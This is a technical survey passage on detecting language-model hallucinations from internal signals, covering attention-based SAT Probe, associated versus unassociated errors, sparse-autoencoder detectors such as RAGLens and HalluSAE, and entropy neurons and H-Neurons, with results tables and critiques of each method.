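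Its accuracy was 70.7% on ParaRel, 69.8% on Natural Questions and 60.8% on TruthfulQA, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on the raw activations of the same neurons reached 67.8%, 62.6% and 52.0%, and one trained on the last-layer hidden state did worse still. The mechanistic signal thus beat plain probes, although the study tested only the last layer's hidden state, which is often not the best one. Multiplying each activation by its gradient, with no noise, gave 68.9%, 68.3% and 60.1%, so most of the gain comes from measuring how sensitive the output is to each neuron.

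The detector may not use the distinction between early and late failures. Its input has 4,800 numbers, which is three types of component times the 1,600 numbers in a GPT-2 XL hidden state, so it doesn't include separate scores for each of the model's 48 layers. The researchers also trained and tested it on the same datasets, so how well it works on others is unknown.

They also describe a repair method that trains the attention heads and feed-forward networks in layers 20 to 25 to write more information about the true answer. They report good results over a tenfold range of the weight given to this training goal. But since the method trains on true answers, it could improve accuracy even if failures in those layers had not caused the original errors. For comparison, they applied MEND, an existing method for editing stored facts, to the last three feed-forward networks. Extending MEND to attention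 did not significantly improve the results.

### Attention to the constraints in a question

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) proposes SAT Probe, a detector that needs only attention weights. SAT Probe treats a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. For example, a request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the dates. The hypothesis is that a model is more likely to satisfy a constraint if it attends strongly to the words that express that constraint.

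For each head h in each layer l, the detector takes the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to the constraint's tokens and keeps the largest, A. It uses the largest because the important token isn't always the last one. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, most of the attention goes to "Oubre". A logistic regression then estimates the chance that the answer satisfies the constraint:

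$$P(\text{satisfied}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\,A_{l,h} + b\right)$$

When a question has several constraints, the detector multiplies the estimates for each one. If an answer has a 0.9 chance of meeting the author constraint and a 0.4 chance of meeting the date constraint, its overall score is 0.36. Multiplying assumes that the two failures are independent. The separate estimates show which constraint is more likely to have failed, which a model's overall confidence in its answer can't show.

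The researchers tested the detector on three Llama-2 models with more than 40,000 prompts from ten datasets. Seven datasets have one constraint per question, and the other three have two. The main baseline was confidence, the probability the model gave to its own answer. The table shows AUROCs, where "both" is a classifier that uses attention and confidence together.

| Question | 7B: confidence | 7B: SAT Probe | 7B: both | 70B: confidence | 70B: SAT Probe | 70B: both |
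|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
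| Headquarters location | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Book by author and date | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Nobel winner born in a city | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Word by first and last letter | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

On average, SAT Probe is about as good as confidence, which needs no training. Its largest leads are on mother tongue and citizenship, which are often predictable from a name. On the other single-constraint questions, confidence matches or beats it. The two signals produce different errors, so combining them usually helps. The study did not include a plain probe on hidden states.

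Attention weights partly reflect how well known the subject is. A regression on them predicted basketball players' popularity, measured by the number of links on their Wikidata pages, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. But popularity alone detected errors less well than attention did in all four datasets where the researchers could measure it, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74 for the 7B model. For the 70B model on football teams, the gap was only 0.01.

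For the 7B model, a single classifier trained on all seven single-constraint datasets did nearly as well as separate ones. For the 70B model it did worse, scoring 0.69 instead of 0.79 on songs and 0.76 instead of 0.81 on birth years. The training and test questions were still of the same kinds, so this test doesn't show whether the detector would work on a new relation.

### Predicting an error before the answer

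SAT Probe's inputs are all available at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer, so a system could use them to decline a question, look up the answer or pass the question to a larger model. Confidence is available only after the last layer, but SAT Probe can work before the model finishes computing the first token of the answer. For the 7B and 13B models, attention from the first half of the layers worked about as well as attention from all of them on most datasets, so stopping there would save half the computing time on questions the model was going to get wrong. For the 70B model, stopping early made detection slightly worse.

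The classifier makes its prediction before the model answers, so two different answers to the same question, such as "1984" and "1986", get the same score. The researchers also specified which words were constraints for the detector, and these are harder to find in ordinary conversation than in a template.

More fundamentally, attention weights don't show which attribute the heads extract from the subject. SAT Probe should therefore be good at detecting unfamiliar subjects like Orica, but worse at detecting errors like answering Paris instead of Toulouse, where the model attends to the subject but retrieves the wrong attribute.

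### Errors that come from real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this possibility directly. They call an error an associated hallucination when it comes from a strong association learned in training. For example, a model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu because his name appears with Chicago so often in training text. If a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland, the error is an unassociated hallucination.

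They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata. They checked the answers by matching names and dates, and used another language model as judge when matching failed. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's prediction changed. They labelled an error associated if the prediction changed more than it did for the average correct answer, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

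The researchers then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
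| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well, but none reliably detected associated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and cleared 93% of true answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and cleared 68% of true answers. Sampling five answers and checking their consistency did no better, with AUROCs of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

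The theory of recall explains this pattern well, but the detector based on it, SAT Probe, wasn't the better one. SAT Probe uses attention to the subject, which did about as well as the last-token hidden state on unassociated errors and worse on associated ones. On Mistral, it did worse on both (0.58 against 0.63, and 0.87 against 0.92).

An overall AUROC can hide poor performance on associated errors, which were 16% of Llama's mistakes. A detector that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. The share of associated errors also depends on what people ask. They made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects, by Wikipedia page views, but 29% on the most popular ones. In Yu and colleagues' data, 68% of errors were late-site. Late-site errors are classified by where the causal effects are largest and associated errors by attention to the subject,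 but both categories include errors in which a familiar subject leads to a wrong attribute.

The same split appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it could have answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the rate for them only to 33%. The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge and not whether the result is true. (Other researchers have found SAE features that mark an entity as known or unknown, which fits this conclusion.)

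### Whether the labels produce the result

One objection is that the labels partly guarantee this result. The researchers defined associated errors by their strong dependence on attention to the subject, so attention to the subject unsurprisingly fails to separate them from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to evidence they did not use for labelling. Corrupting the hidden states at the subject and at the last token affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways. By layer 25, last-token hidden states were also equally varied in both groups, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each, compared with 0.5 for unassociated errors. These measurements aren't fully independent, since a prediction that depends heavily on the subject is likely to show that dependence in several measurements.

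A controlled experiment avoids the problem by setting the strength of the association in advance. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and trained small GPT-2-like models on the biographies of half of them. They used each person's surname to determine an attribute such as birthplace with probability ρ, and otherwise chose the attribute at random. As ρ rose to 0.9, perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention score and a linear probe all became much worse at detecting hallucinations. The result held when they added information about the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

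Some of this failure is unavoidable. Suppose nine in ten people with a certain surname come from one city. If a person with that surname is absent from a model's training text, the model's best guess is that city, and nothing inside the model could reveal that the guess is wrong. A detector could at best recognize that the answer is a guess. Cases like Obama's birthplace are different because the training text contains the right answer.

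Wang and colleagues also tested real facts with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often the things named in the question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. All five kinds of detector did worse as this overlap increased, for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than guessing. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, for which the researchers had no internal signals, also gave more confident and consistent answers when the overlap was high. Overlap is only a rough stand-in for a misleading association, since true answers also share articles with their subjects. But together with the results on invented biographies, these results make it unlikely that the low scores come only from how Cheang and colleagues sorted their errors.

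### Other sources of evidence about truth

A detector that can't separate the two kinds of answer at the end of the prompt might still find a signal elsewhere. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two sources of information about whether an answer is true. One depends on the flow of information from the question to the answer, much like the attention that SAT Probe measures. The other comes from the written answer itself and doesn't need that flow. Which one a model relies on is linked to whether the fact is within its knowledge. A detector that reads the hidden states of the answer could therefore use evidence that isn't available at the end of the prompt, but it would have to wait for the model to write the answer. This evidence may not separate associated errors from correct answers, because a model that has learned a false association may also represent its own answer as plausible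 when it processes it again.

Hidden states may also contain little information that can't be recovered from the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares probes with the model's output probabilities after correcting for poor calibration, a mismatch between the stated probabilities and how often the model is right. This mismatch accounted for most of the apparent hidden knowledge. The rest, which no correction of the output could recover, added between 0.008 and 0.076 in AUROC.

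## Training a detector on sparse-autoencoder features

A single number in a hidden state rarely means much by itself. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains that a language model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another network, meant to separate them. If one of the resulting features tracked only unsupported claims, a detector could rely on it alone.

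### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state h of D numbers into K feature activations z, with K much larger than D. The decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state from them:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e) \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

The function f sets most activations to zero. A common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. To train the SAE, researchers collect hidden states from one layer while the model reads a large amount of text. They leave the model unchanged and adjust the SAE to reduce a loss such as

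$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt hidden state, and the second penalizes active features. The training text has no labels, so training does not direct the SAE towards hallucinations.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the SAE has four features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder measures how far the hidden state extends in each direction and subtracts 0.5. For h = (3, 2), this gives 2.5, 1.5, −3.5 and −2.5. ReLU turns the last two into zeros, so only the first two features are active. The decoder adds 2.5 × (1, 0) and 1.5 × (0, 1) to get (2.5, 1.5). Its squared distance from h is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty on the activations is 0.1 × (2.5 + 1.5) = 0.4, and the loss is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

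Real SAEs are much larger. One that Google released for its open model Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 features for hidden states of 3,584 numbers, with about 30 active at a time. The features come without names, so researchers usually label each one by collecting the passages that activate it most and having a language model summarize what they share. If the first toy feature were active mainly on dates and the second mainly on companies, a reader could describe the hidden state as being about a date and a company.

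### RAGLens

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built RAGLens, which uses SAE features to detect contextual hallucinations. The model reads the supplied text and the answer, and the SAE encodes the hidden state at each token of the answer. RAGLens then takes each feature's maximum over the answer:

$$\bar{z}_k = \max_{t} z_{t,k}$$

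A feature that is active on a single invented date therefore counts in full, where an average would dilute it.

The next step is to choose features by mutual information, which measures in bits how much a feature's value reveals about the label. Suppose half the answers are hallucinated, and a feature is active in 40% of them but in only 10% of the supported answers. It is active in 25% of all answers. If H(p) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability p, the mutual information is

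$$H(0.25) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.4) + H(0.1)\right] \approx 0.811 - 0.720 = 0.091$$

A perfect feature would score 1, and one equally common in both groups would score 0. RAGLens estimates this score by sorting each feature's values into 50 bins, then keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring features.

Finally, RAGLens fits a generalized additive model, which learns a separate curve f for each feature and adds up the results:

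$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(\bar{z}_j)$$

Here P is the probability of a hallucination. Suppose β₀ is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%. If one feature's curve adds 1.5 and another's subtracts 0.3, the total is 0.2 and the probability rises to 55%. A user can see how much each feature contributed and which token activated it most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve for a feature labelled "unsupported numeric/time specifics" rises with activation, while a feature labelled as marking grounded tokens lowers the estimated risk. But with 1,000 curves, the explanation is only readable if a few of them contribute much more than the rest.

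Xiong and colleagues compared RAGLens with 20 other detectors on answers written by two LLaMA-2 models. The table gives AUROCs for RAGLens, ReDeEP and the probe SAPLMA.

| Detector | RAGTruth, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 7B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.857 |
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.842 |
| SAPLMA | 0.711 | 0.803 | 0.650 | 0.709 |

RAGLens had the highest AUROC in every column. With LLaMA-2-7B, it also scored between 0.819 and 0.884 on each of the three RAGTruth tasks separately, so its overall RAGTruth score does not come only from telling the tasks apart. Some of the other baselines look unreliable, because perplexity and three similar methods have identical scores for the 7B and 13B models even though the two models wrote different answers.

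The SAE itself may contribute little to this lead. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the SAE features with LLaMA-2-7B's raw hidden states and kept the rest of the procedure, detection was about as good as long as the classifier used many dimensions. The hidden states did worse only when the classifier was limited to a few inputs, especially on single-task datasets. The SAE therefore concentrates the signal in fewer features, which makes a detector easier to inspect but no more accurate when it can use many inputs.

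Much of the detector's lead comes from the other steps. On RAGTruth's summaries, the AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.751 when the detector used only the last token's features, and to 0.766 when logistic regression replaced the additive model.

### Transfer and revision

Xiong and colleagues also trained RAGLens on one dataset and tested it on others. AggreFact contains summaries written by older models, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. The AUROCs below are from using LLaMA-2-7B to read the answers.

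| Training data | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

A detector trained on RAGTruth transferred well to other datasets, while one trained on AggreFact performed close to chance on RAGTruth. The researchers credit RAGTruth's variety of tasks. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because a detector trained on TofuEval, which has only one task, also transferred well to RAGTruth. Within RAGTruth, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.825 on questions and 0.644 on business descriptions, while one trained on business descriptions scored 0.539 on summaries.

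These tests compared RAGLens only with the model's own verdict when asked to check the answer, which was near chance for LLaMA-2-7B (0.48 to 0.57). They show that RAGLens can transfer, but not whether SAE features help it do so, because they didn't include a plain probe for comparison.

In another experiment, LLaMA-2-7B revised 450 of its RAGTruth answers. One prompt contained only a general warning that the answer had hallucinations, and another also listed the suspicious phrases that RAGLens had found. GPT-4o judged 37.8% of the original answers hallucinated, compared with 36.4% after the general warning and 34.2% after the list of phrases. Human annotators checked 45 of the answers and found a larger improvement, from 71.1% to 62.2% after the general warning and 55.6% after the list. In this small sample, the two prompts differed by only three answers. The experiment did not test a list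 of random phrases, so any list might have made the model revise more carefully.

### HalluSAE

RAGLens chooses features by their statistical link to the label. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how much each feature pushes the model towards a wrong answer. They studied factual hallucinations in Gemma-2-9B. To choose layers, they first measured how far an answer's feature activations were from the average for truthful answers at each layer. They call the square of this distance potential energy. The gap in potential energy between hallucinated and truthful answers grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35, which they describe as a phase transition.

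The physical language adds little to the measurement. Distance is measured from the average of the truthful answers, which gives those answers a built-in advantage. The gap can also widen just because activations get larger in later layers.

Within those layers, each feature i gets a score

$$C_i = z_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

where d is the feature's decoder vector and u is the vector the model uses to score a token at the output. If a model answers Jeddah instead of Riyadh, a feature has a high score if it directly favours "Jeddah" over "Riyadh". HalluSAE keeps the 100 features with the largest average scores and trains a logistic regression on their activations.

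Chen and colleagues call these features causal, but they did not test whether changing a feature changes the answer. The score also leaves out everything later layers do with the feature's output.

When trained on HaluEval, HalluSAE had an AUROC of 0.929 on new HaluEval answers and 0.804 on TriviaQA. SAPLMA scored 0.791 and 0.643, and HaloScope, a classifier on hidden states from several layers, scored 0.844 and 0.789. HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope on TriviaQA is only 0.015. Elsewhere in the paper, HalluSAE's TriviaQA AUROC is 0.840, and this discrepancy of 0.036 is more than twice that lead.

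The researchers singled out four features and named the error that each seems to produce.

| Feature | Kind of error | Examples | Hallucinations among the ten strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 27, 9659 | A fixed year | Always answers 1993 | 10 |
| Layer 28, 87984 | A shifted number | Four years too late, 0.2 billion too low | 10 |
| Layer 23, 71479 | Confusion within a field | Tesla and Edison, Newton and Einstein | 9 |
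| Layer 24, 35793 | Confusion of celebrities across fields | Tolkien and Rowling, Jobs and Gates | 10 |

The high counts in the last column were guaranteed, because the researchers picked these features for being most active on hallucinations. The features' names are also doubtful. Tolkien and Rowling both wrote fantasy novels, and Jobs and Gates both founded computer companies, so neither pair crosses fields. The first feature might simply represent the year 1993, in which case it would also be active when 1993 is the right answer.

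### Checking a feature's label

A feature can be a good detector and still have the wrong label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Labels can also be too broad. Another feature, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase for "living room".

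For RAGLens, GPT-5 wrote each feature's label from 24 examples. The prompt described the feature as related to hallucination before showing the examples, which made a label about hallucination more likely. Xiong and colleagues then tested the label "unsupported numeric/time specifics" by having GPT-5 use it to predict the feature's activation on 24 new answers. The predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real activations, which supports the label. But the correlation might also be fairly high if the feature were active on all numbers and dates, including supported ones.

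Editing the source can show which of these possibilities is right. Xiong and colleagues did this with a similar feature, for precise numbers that the source doesn't support. A model had written that a military medal's eligibility ran from January 1, 2021, though the article gave no year. The feature's activation on the date dropped when the researchers added 2021 to the article, but stayed high when they added 2023 instead. The answer was the same each time, so the feature must depend on whether the source supports the number. This is the best evidence for any of the hallucination labels, but it covers only one feature and three hand-picked answers.

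Liu and Deng object that labels based on activating text are only correlational, since they describe when a feature is active and not what it does. They predict a feature's effect from the model's weights, then set its activation to zero. In 88% to 100% of pairs, doing this to a feature linked to a coherent group of tokens changed the predicted token's score more than removing a comparable feature did. The method is harder to apply to a feature for "unsupported claim", which doesn't correspond to any particular token, than to one that promotes a word like "frozen". Xiong and colleagues changed the numeric feature in a few examples and found, puzzlingly, that raising it made the model avoid giving an invented age. The feature may therefore signal that support is missing rather than cause the model to invent details.

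### Choices that affect the result

Middle layers worked best for RAGLens on summaries and questions, but the choice of layer mattered little on business descriptions. In HalluSAE, layers 23 to 35 outperformed the first 13 layers by 0.12 on HaluEval and 0.07 on TriviaQA. Dictionary size, the number of features in the SAE, mattered little in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, which ranged from about 16,000 features to a million. The number of active features the SAE allowed per token and the number of features the classifier could use mattered more, and detection improved as either increased.

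RAGLens also did better with activations taken before the function f sets most of them to zero. With Llama-3.2-1B on TofuEval, its accuracy (averaged over the two classes) was 68.7% with these values and 56.4% with the sparse ones. Before f, each value is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant, as in a linear probe. Using more features and skipping the sparse step both make the detector more like a plain probe and harder to interpret.

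Taking the maximum over tokens has its own side effect. Xiong and colleagues show that, for a feature that is rarely active, the information in the maximum is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T\,(p_1-p_0)^2}{\bar{p}}$$

where π is the share of hallucinated answers, T is the length of an answer, p₁ and p₀ are the chances that the feature is active at a token of a hallucinated or a supported answer, and p̄ is their average. Longer answers make the feature more informative, provided both kinds of answer have the same length. If hallucinated answers are longer, even a feature with p₁ = p₀ will tend to have a higher maximum on them, and the detector may learn length instead of support.

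The SAE's training text can also matter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained its first SAEs for chat models on ordinary text, then adapted them to real chat responses. On a task involving user requests, this closed about half the gap between a detector trained on SAE features and a plain probe.

### The case against SAE features

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B. They expected classifiers based on a few SAE features to transfer better than plain probes, because a few meaningful features should leave less room for accidental correlations. They tested both on new datasets and new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The plain probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on this test set. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar data but clearly worse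 on the new data.

The SAE had lost relevant information. A plain probe trained on hidden states rebuilt by the SAE scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and their team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test with 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary classifiers on hidden states and then from those five plus SAE classifiers. They chose SAE classifiers for 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. The SAE classifiers also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets with altered test data,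 such as translated text, they often transferred worse than logistic regression on hidden states.

One of their comparisons bears directly on RAGLens. When every method used only the last token, SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting them take the maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline was still limited to the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then added a probe that learns which tokens to use:

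$$s = \sum_t \text{softmax}_t(h_t \cdot q)\,(h_t \cdot v)$$

The vector q determines each token's weight, and v determines its score. When this probe was added to the comparison, the SAE classifiers' share of wins fell to 8.7%. RAGLens also combines all tokens, while SAPLMA, as Azaria and Mitchell designed it, uses only the last one. RAGLens's lead over SAPLMA may therefore also come from combining tokens.

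These tasks are not hallucination detection, and a plain probe that is almost perfect on harmful requests leaves little room for improvement. The closest general test is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether Gemma 2 models represent a question as answerable. Plain probes beat SAE features within each domain, and both transferred inconsistently to other domains.

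### Finding shortcuts by inspection

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that these experiments do not test SAEs themselves. In his view, even an SAE that separated a model's concepts perfectly might not transfer better, because a classifier restricted to a few features can still rely on the wrong ones. A fairer test would let a person inspect the features and discard the obviously irrelevant ones.

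Inspecting SAE features did help DeepMind's researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, which worked only because the harmless dataset alone contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before training either kind of detector, so the plain probe's excellent transfer partly depended on a discovery made with an SAE.

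But an SAE may not be necessary for such discoveries. In a dataset of human- and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI-written passages more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Having a language model discard irrelevant features improved transfer on two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the total drop in performance on new data.

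SAE features had a clearer advantage when the labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical sentences in a grammar dataset. On sentences whose labels differed from the majority answer of three language models, this feature did much better than a probe trained on the dataset's labels. Hallucination datasets also contain labelling errors, so a feature learned without labels could help find them.

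Nobody appears to have shown the full benefit for hallucination detection, which would require finding a shortcut in a detector's features, removing it, and then outperforming an equally cleaned-up plain probe on new data. RAGLens is an obvious detector to try this on first. Two of its features for LLaMA-2-13B have labels about opening hours and outdoor seating, which are common topics in RAGTruth's business descriptions. If the detector relies on such features, removing them might improve its scores on summaries, where a version trained only on business descriptions scored 0.565.

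## Reading confidence and hallucination neurons

A detector can read neuron activations directly from a model's feed-forward networks, whereas reading sparse autoencoder features requires training an autoencoder first. Two kinds of neuron look useful for detecting hallucinations. Entropy neurons adjust how confident the model is in its next token, and H-Neurons tend to contribute more to false answers than to true ones.

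### Entropy neurons

A model normalizes the last layer's hidden state, rescaling it to a standard size, before the output matrix turns it into a score for each token, or logit. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied last-layer neurons with large output vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training usually penalizes large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful.

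In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on the logits when the output matrix is applied. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. Their output favours no particular token, but it makes the hidden state larger. Normalization then shrinks the whole vector more, including the parts that determine the logits.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The output matrix uses the first two as the logits for "Riyadh" and "Jeddah" and ignores the third. LLaMA models normalize by dividing by the root mean square (learned scaling factors are left out here). With only two tokens, the probability of Riyadh depends on the difference between the logits:

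$$P(\text{Riyadh}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{logit}_{\text{Riyadh}}-\text{logit}_{\text{Jeddah}})}}$$

| Hidden state | Root mean square | Logits | Probability of Riyadh |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.67 and 0.33 | 79% |
| (5, 1, 7) | 5 | 1.00 and 0.20 | 69% |

In the second row, an entropy neuron has added 6 to the third number. The model is less confident, but Riyadh is still its top choice, because dividing both logits by the same positive number cannot change their order.

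To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They repeated the test with the normalization held constant. The comparison showed that about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect depended on the normalization in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models.

Entropy neurons can work as a hedge. One in GPT-2 Small makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. On repeated text, where the model becomes very sure of what comes next, keeping this neuron's activation from rising above its usual level cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%.

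This makes entropy neurons a plausible warning sign, but Stolfo and colleagues studied the prediction of ordinary text and left question answering to future work. Later studies used the neurons for other purposes. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating them shifted models between using supplied text and stored knowledge more than almost any control ablation did. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and the chat models made from them, so these neurons do not explain why the two differ in confidence.

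None of these studies scored answers by their entropy-neuron activations, so they give no AUROC to compare with a plain probe's. Such scores might improve only slightly on simpler measures, since any change these neurons make to the model's confidence is already reflected in its output probabilities. The scores also seem unlikely to catch errors like saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which models often state as confidently as correct answers.

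### How to find H-Neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from labelled answers instead of a known mechanism. They had a model answer TriviaQA questions ten times each, then kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that stated the answer, such as "Riyadh" in "The capital is Riyadh".

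Next, they measured how much each neuron j contributed to the output of its feed-forward network at each token t:

$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\|z_{j,t}\,w_j\|}{\|f_t\|}$$

Here z is the neuron's activation, w is its fixed output vector and f is the output of the whole network. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.3 has a contribution of (2 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.05 if the network's output has length 12. This measures only size, so it does not show whether the neuron makes the answer more or less likely.

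For each response, the researchers averaged the contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They treated only the answer tokens of wrong responses as positive examples for the classifier. The other tokens of wrong responses counted as negative, so a neuron that is active throughout a wrong response would not stand out. (The formula in the paper labels correct answers as positive instead, which contradicts the text and is probably a slip.)

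Finally, they trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the weights θ to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\sum_j |\theta_j|$$

This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly nine of them among its 458,752 neurons (about 0.02 per thousand).

Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximized the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's own accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that can be suppressed without making the model's answers worse.

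### Detection and transfer

The table shows how accurately classifiers trained on TriviaQA detected hallucinations. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. NQ-Open is Natural Questions without source documents, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about invented things, such as medicines.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
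|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 71.3% (56.8%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
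| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

H-Neurons beat random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons and kept most of their accuracy on biomedical questions. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where they did worse than guessing. The other models' high scores on these questions may come partly from an easier task. The right response to a question about an invented medicine is to say you don't know it, so a classifier could do well by distinguishing refusals from answers.

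Gao and colleagues compared H-Neurons with random neurons, which are a weak baseline, but not with a plain probe on hidden states. Their results therefore show that a few neurons carry a usable signal, but not that reading those neurons works better than probing hidden states.

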